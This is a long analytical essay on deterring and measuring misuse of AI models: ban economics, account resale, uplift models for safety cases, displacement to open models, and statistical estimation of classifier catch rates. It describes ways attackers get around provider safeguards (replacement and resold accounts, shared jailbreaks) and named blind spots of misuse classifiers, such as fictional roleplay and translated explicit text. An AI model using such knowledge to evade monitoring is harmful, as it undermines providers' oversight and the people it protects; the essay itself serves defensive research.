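The economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime in 1968. In his model, a person commits a crime if the expected benefit exceeds the expected punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected punishment is the chance of being caught times the size of the penalty, so a 1 percent chance of a $200 loss deters as much as a 40 percent chance of a $5 loss. Since catching people is expensive, under this model governments could save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely.

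Real offenders seem to respond more to a higher chance of being caught than to longer sentences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the evidence for the first effect is much more consistent. Much of this evidence concerns police patrols and prison, so it may not apply well to account bans.

Becker's calculation probably describes a professional with thousands of accounts better than a novice. The professional can treat bans as a routine expense and work out the average expense per account. A novice with one account has no average to rely on and may not know how likely a ban is. If he believes the provider catches almost everyone, he may never try, even if the true chance of being caught is small.

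*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a separate service for biology questions that would make punishment for misuse both likely and severe. Users would have to submit identification such as a passport, and the provider would refer anyone it caught seeking help with a biological weapon to the FBI. The penalty would therefore be a criminal investigation rather than the price of an account. If such a project takes 100 requests and the provider has a 5 percent chance of catching each one, it has a 99.4 percent chance of catching the person before the project is finished, assuming the chances are independent.

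Redwood Research also proposes charging perhaps five times the usual price for this service. The higher price would pay for the monitoring and encourage people to use the ordinary model when they can. It would do little to deter a terrorist, who needs only hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers.

The essay treats cybercrime differently because thousands of people already hack for a living, and AI mainly makes their work cheaper. To keep the damage below $100 million, it might be enough to prevent criminals from making more than 100,000 requests, which implies an average of $1,000 in damage per request. If hackers earned a tenth of what their victims lost, they would make $100 per request, far more than the $2 that bans add to their costs in the example above. The cost of new accounts would not deter such hackers, so a provider would have to block their requests or interrupt their attacks.

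### How thin were spammers' profits?

In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, the computers they observed were assigned almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, and their orders came to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails.

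Spam delivery cost a little under $80 per million emails on the open market, according to anecdotal reports. Anyone who hired a spammer at that price would have lost most of his money, even before sharing the revenue with the pharmacy. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, since sending more email cost them almost nothing. They estimated that the whole network could generate about $3.5 million in sales a year. That estimate is very uncertain, because it rests on 28 orders that nobody actually paid for. (The copied website showed an error at checkout.)

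Large email providers blocked nearly all of this spam. In the researchers' test accounts, about 0.007 percent of the pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, 0.002 percent at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The campaign continued anyway, partly because many smaller domains seemed to have no effective filter and the spammers could send hundreds of millions of messages elsewhere for almost nothing. But filtering probably helped make spam unprofitable for people who had to pay someone else to send it.

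The pharmacies had thin margins too. In the accounts of one program that sold drugs through spam, profit was about 16 percent of revenue. If sales had stayed the same, a 20 percent increase in costs would have eliminated that profit.

### Cutting off payments

Sellers of spam-advertised goods need a bank that accepts card payments for them, and few banks are willing. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites the same group's 2011 finding that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95 percent of the spam it studied. A seller can replace a suspended web domain within minutes for a few dollars, but a seller whose bank account is closed may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars and spend weeks finding another bank.

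Much of that loss comes from money the bank holds back in case customers demand refunds. Banks commonly withhold 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, so a seller with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 at stake. High-risk sellers may also pay fees of 10 percent or more on each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent. These costs make c very large, so even a small chance of losing the account matters.

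McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when companies began to attack this weak point. Over two years, they tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales programs (25 for drugs and 15 for pirated software), and 429 went through. Card records showed which bank had handled each purchase. The researchers also obtained data on roughly 170 complaints by brand owners about the programs' bank accounts.

In November 2011, a large software company began making coordinated complaints. Until then, four banks had handled payments for 13 of the software programs. Three of the four soon disappeared from the data, and the programs tried 11 new banks. One of the three was caught in an unrelated banking crisis, so the complaints don't explain all of the disruption. But many more orders failed, and McCoy and colleagues describe the result as the "decimation" of pirated software sales paid for by credit card.

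Drug sellers faced a less carefully organized campaign and suffered less, though some programs closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payments and completed fewer orders. Some sellers were also better prepared. 33Drugs, a pharmacy program, had accounts at several banks, so losing one would not stop its sales. AI users who keep spare accounts have the same advantage.

The study appeared in October 2012, less than a year after the software complaints began, so it shows that the effect lasted for months but not whether it lasted for years. It also can't measure lost sales exactly, because some programs had learned to recognize undercover buyers and may have refused the researchers' orders while still selling to real customers.

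### How quickly do attackers recover?

Sellers of fake Twitter accounts recovered much faster. In a 2013 study, researchers bought accounts from underground sellers and used them to build a classifier. It caught 95 percent of fake accounts with 99.99 percent precision, and Twitter used it to find and suspend millions of accounts. One seller complained that "all of the stock got suspended", including his competitors' accounts.

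Immediately afterward, 90 percent of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, the share was 50 percent. Strangely, the sellers did not change their prices. But a buyer who gets no refund for dead accounts really pays

price per working account = price / (1 − share suspended on arrival).

By this measure, the price rose tenfold at first and was still double its original level after two weeks, although the advertised price stayed the same. Such accounts had cost only a few cents each, so even a tenfold increase would leave them cheaper than most AI subscriptions.

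Some of the same researchers later studied underground sales of Google accounts that had been verified by phone. Requiring a phone number is a way to make accounts more expensive, but sellers found that free internet phone services could supply the numbers, and the price of the accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent. The decline lasted until Google penalized verifications from the phone services that sellers abused most. An account requirement can lose much of its value when attackers find a cheap way to meet it.

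Police action against attack-for-hire websites has had similarly short-lived effects. These sites let customers pay to knock other people's websites or internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic. Police in several countries seized many of the sites in December 2022 and more in 2023. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere found that the first wave of seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent for at most about six weeks, and that the second wave had little effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before.

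Across these cases, enforcement seems to work longest when it removes something that takes a long time to replace. Sellers needed weeks to find a bank but could set up a new website in a day. There are only a few cases, and the researchers measured different things in each. Still, an ordinary AI account is more like a Twitter account than a merchant's bank account, so the effects of an isolated wave of bans probably fade within weeks. Continuous enforcement can have a longer effect if the provider keeps updating its detectors.

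### Measuring attackers' time

Money is not the main obstacle for every attacker. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which measures the time lost to a ban, also models how many people would give up. Its purpose is to estimate uplift, which here means the additional harm people would cause because an AI model is available.

The developer first measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need, and the developer grades each answer testers obtain on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). The result is a curve, E(r), for the time a person spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. The developer adds the time lost to bans, which experts adjust for illegal methods that testers can't try, such as buying a forged passport.

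Experts then estimate how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time t, and how much damage a success would cause. There are three success curves: p_none(t) without the AI model, p_pre(t) with an unprotected version and p_post(t) with the protected version. Risk is

R = a × D × average of p(T),

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success and T is the time each person is willing to spend. Using p_none in this formula gives the existing risk, and using p_post gives the risk with the protected model. Uplift is the difference:

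U = R_post − R_none.

The remaining step is to calculate p_post from the tests. If an attacker can make use of Q answers per week, an unprotected model gives him r answers in r/Q weeks. With safeguards, he needs E(r) more weeks to get to the same point, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose a project requires 100 answers and the attacker can use five a week. With an unprotected model, the project takes 20 weeks. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 weeks, including 15 lost to bans, it takes 50 weeks. Without AI, it takes 100 weeks. Suppose also that 100 people attempt the project each year and that those who put in enough time each have a 10 percent chance of success. The numbers in the table are invented.

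| Situation | Weeks needed | People willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.2 | – |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 40 of 100 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Protected model | 50 | 10 of 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Protected model, but replacing an account takes no time | 35 | 20 of 100 | 2 | 1.8 |

The safeguards reduce uplift by 79 percent, even though everyone who persists eventually gets all 100 answers. If bans cause no delay, the reduction is only 53 percent. The outcome depends as much on people's patience as on the safeguards. If all 100 attackers were willing to spend a year on the project, the safeguards would prevent nothing.

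Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. They assume that:

- nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of effort;
- the number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year;
- each attempt is independent of the others;
- AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes;
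- attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model;
- attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more.

Assuming a fixed number of attempts could make the estimate too high or too low. A helpful AI model might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, while a visible risk of arrest might discourage some who would have. The estimate includes neither effect unless the experts adjust for it. It is also doubtful that attempts are independent, because one person can publish a jailbreak that saves everyone else weeks of work.

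The proposal includes two defenses against shared jailbreaks. First, the developer would buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price fell below what a novice might pay. Second, it would keep testing after release and fix any serious weakness within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Because weapons projects are slow, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

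The researchers call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution about safety cases that depend on its details. The model is hardest to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm or an attack takes only days, because the developer would have little time to react. It therefore fits a novice's months of work on a biological weapon much better than the data thefts described earlier, some of which took hours.

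### Identity checks and resold access

Identity checks can make bans more expensive for attackers without raising costs for everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a passport or other government ID and a live selfie, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The company said this applied to a small number of cases in which it saw signs of fraud or abuse. A suspicious user who is banned therefore needs a new identity as well as a new email address to return, while most honest users keep their cheap and convenient accounts.

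The check takes about two minutes for someone with a valid ID, though some users objected to it on privacy grounds. An attacker's cost depends on how easy it is to borrow, buy or forge an identity. As with the phone-verified Google accounts, a requirement that is expensive for one person may be cheap for a seller who meets it thousands of times.

Resellers help people avoid both bans and identity checks. They open the accounts and sell access to other people, who never deal with the provider. When the provider closes an account, the reseller moves the customer to another. The reseller pays for the bans and can spread the expense over all his customers, including those who use the model for harmless work and just want a lower price or live in a country where it isn't available.

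The distillation campaigns described earlier used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. If each account cost $5, the total would be $120,000, or 0.7 cents per exchange. At $200 each, it would be $4.8 million, or about 29 cents per exchange. That might be too much for someone writing fake reviews, but an AI company could easily consider it a good price for training data.

The main unknown in these estimates is the real cost of replacement accounts. AI providers could measure it by regularly buying accounts and resold access, as the researchers did with Twitter accounts. They would need to record how many accounts work on arrival and how long they last, because the Twitter study shows that the advertised price can stay the same while the real cost changes greatly. Stolen API keys need a separate estimate, since the thief pays nothing for the account and the victim may pay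 for the thief's requests.

### When attackers switch to another model

Even a provider with excellent detection can't take more from an attacker than he would lose by going elsewhere. Suppose he earns V using the provider's model and W using the best alternative, after paying for everything except the provider's enforcement. If enforcement costs him K, he will switch when V − K is less than W. His loss is therefore

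loss = min(K, V − W).

For example, an attacker may earn $1,000 from a job with a leading model, and enforcement may cost him $500.

| Profit with the best alternative | What the attacker does | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| $950 | Switches | $50 |
| $700 | Switches | $300 |
| $100 | Stays and pays the cost of enforcement | $500 |

An attacker who switches to an alternative avoids the effect of enforcement completely only if the alternative is just as good. Otherwise he loses something, and stricter enforcement is useful until he switches. After that, his profit would fall further only if the alternative became worse or more expensive.

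Reducing an attacker's profit doesn't necessarily prevent harm, though. A scammer who switches to a weaker model may spend an extra hour correcting its messages but send just as many, and his victims would lose as much as before. In other cases, switching to a slightly weaker model can prevent the harm altogether, because that model can't complete an essential step, such as finding a way into a well-protected network. Displacement is therefore likely to cancel most of the benefit for scam emails and fake posts, which don't require an especially capable model, and less of it for difficult hacking or weapons work.

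Recent reports from Britain suggest that many hackers already have adequate alternatives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine free hacking programs designed for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't monitor or ban them.

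The NCSC found that the AI agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools a typical attacker could already get. The agents mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. For such attacks, the gap between V and W may be small, in which case strict enforcement by Anthropic or OpenAI would cost attackers little.

However, the report doesn't show that bans caused the shift to open models. Some attackers may have chosen them because they were cheaper or more private. The trade in resold access suggests that open models don't suit every attacker equally well, since fewer would buy illegal access to closed models if open ones were just as useful. The price difference between resold access and an open model would indicate how much attackers think they gain from the better model.

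Switching can also help defenders. According to Martin, the hacking programs make so much noise on a network that they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. The NCSC also says that ordinary good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. A less capable model is more likely to fail against well-defended targets, though almost any model can succeed against those that have left a password exposed.

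Switching also makes a banned hacker harder to track, because the provider can no longer see what he is doing. While he uses Claude or ChatGPT, investigators may be able to identify his targets and warn them. Once he runs an open model on his own computer, they have to rely on evidence from the victims' networks or outside reports. A provider that finds an attack in progress therefore has some reason to identify the victims before it closes the account, as long as the delay doesn't let the attacker do more damage.

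Open models also affect how a provider should calculate uplift. If the baseline in the model by Clymer and colleagues includes the open models people can already download, a good open model raises p_none, and the closed model adds less risk even without safeguards. In the example above, suppose an open model reduces the time needed from 100 weeks to 40, and 16 of the 100 people are willing to spend that long. The expected number of successes is then 1.6 a year without the closed model. Releasing the closed model without safeguards would add 2.4 a year. Releasing it with safeguards would add none, because it would take attackers 50 weeks and they would use the open model instead.

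In this example, the closed model's safeguards prevent 2.4 successes a year, compared with 3 without an open model, so displacement cancels a fifth of their benefit. If the open model improved until the project took only 20 weeks, displacement would cancel the whole benefit. Safeguards on closed models are therefore most valuable while open models are clearly weaker, and defenders can use the time before open models catch up to fix their systems.

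## How can a provider estimate what it missed by sampling its own traffic?

Two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit used IBM's search system STAIRS to find evidence in almost 40,000 documents. They needed at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each question and kept asking for more searches until they believed they had them. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) found that the searches had turned up only about 20 percent of the relevant documents on average.

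The lawyers saw only the documents that the system retrieved, and 79 percent of those were relevant, which probably made the searches look thorough. To find out what was missing, Blair and Maron randomly sampled the documents that the searches had not retrieved and gave the samples to the lawyers without saying where they came from. Across 40 questions, the catch rate ranged from 3 to 79 percent.

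Even these figures are upper limits. For most questions, less than 2 percent of the collection was relevant, so Blair and Maron sampled only the parts where they expected to find relevant documents. Any relevant documents elsewhere would lower the catch rate further.

### From a sample to a catch rate

An AI provider can measure its own catch rate in a similar way:

1. Reread the flagged conversations, or a random sample of them, to estimate how many really were misuse.
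2. Draw a random sample of the conversations that no system flagged.
3. Label each conversation in that sample as misuse or harmless.
4. Multiply the share of misuse in the sample by the total number of unflagged conversations.

Suppose a provider confirms 20,000 catches in a month and has 100 million unflagged conversations. It labels a random million of these and finds 80 cases of misuse. Then

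- estimated misses = 80 / 1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 8,000
- catch rate = 20,000 / (20,000 + 8,000) = 71 percent.

Another random sample of a million conversations might have contained 65 cases or 95. The provider can therefore be 95 percent confident that it missed between about 6,250 and 9,750 conversations, and that its catch rate is roughly 67 to 76 percent.

This is a catch rate by conversation. To get one by account, the provider would have to sample accounts it has not acted against and check every conversation in each. That is much more work, because an account with 300 conversations may have misuse in only one of them.

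### How many conversations does the provider have to label?

If p is the share of unflagged conversations that are misuse, and the provider wants an estimate within a fraction e of the true value with 95 percent confidence, it needs about

n = (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

labels. Wei and colleagues calculated the first three rows of the table, and the last row follows from the same formula.

| Share of misuse among unflagged items | Labels for an estimate within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
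|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 960,000 | about 3.8 million | about 15.4 million |

The required sample size grows so quickly because precision depends on how many misses the sample contains. An estimate within 20 percent needs about 96 misses, however many harmless conversations the provider has to read to find them.

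Wei and colleagues' labelers labeled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, 960,000 labels would take 1,600 hours. Chatbot conversations are usually longer than Reddit comments. If a reviewer could read only 60 conversations an hour, the work would keep eight people busy for a year.

A provider may not need that much precision, because an error in the estimated number of misses causes a smaller percentage error in the catch rate. If the provider in the example labeled only about 190,000 conversations, it could estimate its misses within about 50 percent, which would put its catch rate between 63 and 83 percent. Even that wide range would be far more informative than a count of banned accounts.

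Small samples are most misleading when they contain no misuse. If a provider finds none in n random conversations, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true share is below about 3/n, because at that share a sample with no misuse would turn up about 5 percent of the time. For example, if a provider reads 10,000 random unflagged conversations and finds no misuse, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 misses among 100 million unflagged conversations. With 20,000 confirmed catches, its catch rate could be anything from 40 to 100 percent.

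### Sampling more where misuse is likely

Wei and colleagues reduce the number of labels with stratified sampling. A classifier scores all the unflagged items, and the researchers sort them by score into bins of equal size. They label a small pilot sample from each bin to see how common violations are there. They then concentrate the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. The ideal number for each bin is proportional to

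N × √(p × (1 − p)),

where N is the number of items in the bin and p the share that are violations. The overall estimate is the average of the bins' shares, weighted by the bins' sizes.

A poor classifier does not bias this estimate, because people decide what counts as a violation and every bin gets sampled. It only makes the bins less useful, so the researchers need more labels.

They tested the method on the keyword filter described earlier, which had a catch rate of 33 percent. Toxic comments made up 4.1 percent of what the filter let through. To estimate that share within 20 percent of its true value, they needed 2,247 labels with simple random sampling, but about 940 with eight bins and a good classifier. Either estimate would put the filter's catch rate between 29 and 38 percent.

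The method can also help when misuse is much rarer. Suppose the 1 million highest-scoring conversations in the earlier example contain 6,000 of the 8,000 misses, and the other 99 million contain 2,000. An estimate within 20 percent would take about 1.2 million labels with simple random sampling and 410,000 with these two bins. But about 350,000 of those labels would go to the low-scoring bin and turn up only about seven cases, so misuse that the classifier scores near zero still takes many labels to measure. A pilot of 50 conversations would almost certainly find no misuse in that bin, and Wei and colleagues found that larger pilots work better when violations are rare.

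Pinterest has used a related method every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company favors posts with many views and high risk scores when sampling, then corrects for this by giving each sampled post a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

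Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, the researchers multiplied each post's views by the fourth power of its score, and the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When a low-scoring violation turns up in such a sample, it carries so much weight that it can change the whole result. Pinterest also gives every post some chance of selection, whatever its score. A provider that sampled only suspicious conversations would get only an upper limit on its catch rate, as Blair and Maron did.

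### A test on Reddit

Wei and colleagues wanted to show that platforms could feasibly report recall under EU law, so they estimated how many personal attacks the moderators of six Reddit forums removed. They used comments from December 2022 and labeled 400 visible comments per forum, 50 from each of eight bins.

| Forum | Personal attacks among visible comments | Share of all comments removed | Catch rate, at most |
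|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The catch rates are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and counted all of them as personal attacks. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removed comments there were personal attacks, the catch rate would be about 36 percent rather than 84 percent. An AI provider can avoid this problem by rereading the conversations it flagged.

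The small samples add more uncertainty than the researchers acknowledge. They give a range of 9.2 to 10.7 percent for r/politics, but they calculated that an estimate within 20 percent would require 1,033 labels for that forum. With 400 labels, the range should be more like 8 to 14 percent. The figure for r/legaladvice is based on only six personal attacks.

Human labels are imperfect too. Two people who labeled the same 100 comments agreed on 96. But the agreement score that Wei and colleagues report implies that only about seven of the 100 were personal attacks, so four disagreements could change the estimate a lot.

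### When an AI model labels the sample

A language model can label a million conversations much more cheaply than people can. Pinterest's system, for example, processes over a million items a day, and its labels cost about 95 percent less than human review. But as described earlier, the model's false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate when misuse is rare.

Suppose the provider in the example uses a model that recognizes 90 percent of misuse and wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. In a random sample of a million conversations, the model marks 72 of the 80 real misses and about 1,000 harmless conversations. If the provider counts all of these as misses, it will estimate that it missed 107,000 conversations across all its traffic and that its catch rate is 16 percent, when the true rate is 71 percent.

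A standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, adjusts for the labeler's errors:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f),

where r is the labeler's catch rate and f its false-positive rate. In the example, the measured share is 1,072 per million, and the formula gives (0.001072 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 80 per million, which is correct.

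This works only if the provider knows f almost exactly. The table shows what happens if it measures f slightly wrong.

| Provider's estimate of f | Corrected misses per million | Resulting catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095% | 136 | 60% |
| 0.100% (correct) | 80 | 71% |
| 0.105% | 24 | 89% |
| 0.110% | −31 | none possible |

To measure f to within 5 percent, people would have to label about 1.5 million harmless conversations, which is more than the million the provider wanted the model to label.

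Researchers have had this problem when estimating much higher rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI model that compared pairs of comments from peer reviews. The model wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so whenever it marked less than 3.2 percent of a larger set as similar, the corrected share fell below zero and the researchers set it to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one catalog were negative because the researchers estimated the false-positive rate from only three labels.

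The correction also fails when the labeler misses too much. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for defects in the work of AI agents, includes a case in which the judge reported no defects at all, which leaves no way to calculate the true rate. If a judge catches about a fifth of all defects and reports them in 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be between 29 and 56 percent, depending on the judge's false-positive rate. The researchers call this range a rough illustration because they measured the judge's catch rate by type of defect rather than by individual message.

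The formula also assumes that the labeler's error rates are the same for all content, but a model may make more errors on disguised scams than on obvious ones. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates on a random part of the same sample, rather than on a convenient set of examples. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For misuse that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, that threshold would be about 1 in 100,000.

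When misuse is rare, it is simpler to have people reread everything the model marks. In the example, a few reviewers could read the roughly 1,072 marked conversations in a week, discarding the false alarms and keeping the 72 real misses. The provider then only has to divide that count by r to correct for the misuse that the model overlooked.

This still leaves r uncertain. If the model recognizes 90 percent of the misses, the 72 cases imply 80 per million and a catch rate of 71 percent. If it recognizes only half, they imply 144 per million and a catch rate of 58 percent. The lower figure for r may be more realistic, because the provider's classifiers have already failed to flag these cases and a labeling model may miss the same kinds. The reviewers can't correct this, since they never see what the model overlooked. The provider could give people a random sample of the conversations that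 the model marked as harmless, but they would again have to read a huge number to find a few cases.

### Finding blind spots without reading conversations

Even a thousand conversations are a lot to read if users expect privacy. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations of business customers who use its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would need a different justification.

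Anthropic has a tool that avoids some of this reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has Claude summarize each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries and titles each group. Analysts see the groups rather than the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category.

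The researchers used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's misuse classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was in a random sample from Claude.ai, and the researchers compared the average rating of each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged surprisingly few conversations in some of the more concerning groups:

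- They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.
- They flagged 31 percent in a group about unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes.
- They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

These percentages are among the few public figures on how AI misuse classifiers perform on real traffic, but they are not catch rates, because some conversations in each group may have been within the rules. If half of the roleplay conversations broke the rules and all the flags were correct, the classifiers would have caught 62 percent of the violations in that group, not 31 percent. The researchers also picked these groups as examples of likely misses, so the percentages are a poor guide to the classifiers' average performance. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers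 didn't flag.

Clio is less suitable for measuring rare misuse because its privacy protections normally discard groups with too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations and lets a few authorized staff trace the results to individual accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. It could show that classifiers overlook a common kind of scam, but probably not that they missed one person working on a nerve agent.

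In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. The groups studied subjects such as productivity, but outsiders could use a similar arrangement to check a provider's catch rate. At the rate in the earlier example, 250,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 20 misses, enough for a rough estimate if the labels were reliable.

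The pilot suggests that reliable labels would be hard to get. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also removed or altered categories that described how people got around its safeguards, which are the ones an outside auditor would want to see. These changes affected less than 5 percent of the categories and conversations in each study, but misuse is usually a much smaller share than that.

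### Unstored conversations and misuse spread across many

A sample of stored conversations measures the catch rate only for those conversations. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, excluded customers with zero data retention from their analysis. If a provider catches 71 percent of misuse in the traffic it stores, and a fifth of all misuse happens in traffic it doesn't store, its overall catch rate could be anywhere from 57 percent, if it catches none of that fifth, to 77 percent, if it catches all of it.

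The provider could include some unstored traffic by labeling a random share of requests as they arrive and keeping only the totals. But it would have no text to reread, so it couldn't remove the labeling model's false alarms. The provider could also ask customers to do the sampling. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the logs in the customer's own cloud storage, entered public testing in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). A customer could label a random sample of its logs and report only the number of violations. Honest companies might agree, but a front company would report zero violations.

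Sampling single conversations also overstates the catch rate if misuse is visible only across several conversations. A reviewer who saw one of them in a random sample would correctly label it harmless, so the provider would not count the misuse as missed.

In one real case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic, as part of a scheme to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination between accounts did, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

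To count such cases, the provider has to sample something larger than a conversation. It could pick accounts at random and have a model read a month of activity from each. For operations that use many accounts, it would also have to look for connected accounts each time it found a suspicious one. An operation with 100 accounts is about 100 times as likely to turn up in the sample as one with a single account, so the provider should give it a hundredth of the weight when estimating the number of operations. This works only if the provider can find all the connections, which is difficult when operators try to hide them.

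### Why fraud teams let some suspicious payments through

Fraud teams have a different measurement problem, because customers report much of the fraud that gets through but nobody can dispute a blocked payment. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains that the payment company Stripe lets through a random share of the payments it would have blocked and waits to see which ones customers dispute.

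In Manapat's example, a system scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with the highest scores. It releases 5 percent of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 of the 100,000, so the system would have caught about 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments were among those it allowed normally. Its catch rate is therefore 80,000 / 90,000, or 89 percent.

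To limit the losses, a company can release more of the payments that scored just above the threshold and almost none of those that look certain to be fraud. Manapat suggests budgeting for these losses, for example at $10,000 a month. The released payments are also useful for training. When Stripe retrained a model on a later year's data, the model performed much worse in tests. Manapat attributes this mainly to the way the earlier model's blocking had changed the data, rather than to new tricks by fraudsters. Insurers can make a similar mistake if they investigate only suspicious claims, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which recommends choosing claims partly at random.

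An AI provider should not answer a random sample of the dangerous requests it would otherwise block, because it can't take back instructions for making a nerve agent the way a bank can refund a stolen $200. Random sampling would also be easy to exploit. If a provider answered 5 percent of these requests, someone who sent 60 variations of the same request would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

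The provider also has less need than a card company to let blocked cases through. Experts can read the text of a blocked request, whereas a blocked payment often looks the same whether the cardholder or a thief made it. The provider can even have the model write an answer and show it only to reviewers, who judge whether it would have been harmful. The provider still doesn't learn what the user would have asked next or done with the answer, which matters more for an ambiguous request than for an obviously dangerous one. For low-risk subjects with many false alarms, such as basic questions about network security, answering a small random share of blocked requests could be a reasonable way to learn more.

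## What can outside reports, planted tests and overlapping detectors reveal?

A provider can learn about its misses without labeling a million unflagged conversations. Outside reports can prove that a catch rate is below a certain level, but never that it is high. Planted tests, in which hired testers imitate misuse, measure the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of misuse they imitate. A provider can also estimate the catch rate by comparing what two detectors found, but this estimate is usually too high.

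### The ceiling from confirmed misses

If a provider correctly removed T violations and later confirmed that it had missed C others, at least T + C violations existed. The provider caught T of them, so

catch rate ≤ T / (T + C).

Agarwal and colleagues consider a platform with 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, the platform caught at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7 percent, of violations. If it reversed 47,000 of the removals on appeal, T is at most 953,000 and the ceiling falls to 87.2 percent.

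Outsiders can use the same formula to test a claimed catch rate r. The claim is false if

C / T > (1 − r) / r.

For a claim of 95 percent, the right side is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. A company that says it catches 95 percent of violations is therefore wrong if its confirmed misses exceed 5.3 percent of its correct removals. In the example, that share is at least 14 percent.

The ceiling holds even if the people who report misses aren't representative. If they notice only the most obvious violations, C will be too small and the ceiling too high, but the real catch rate will still be below it. New reports can only lower the ceiling, so readers can reject a claimed catch rate above it without waiting for more reports.

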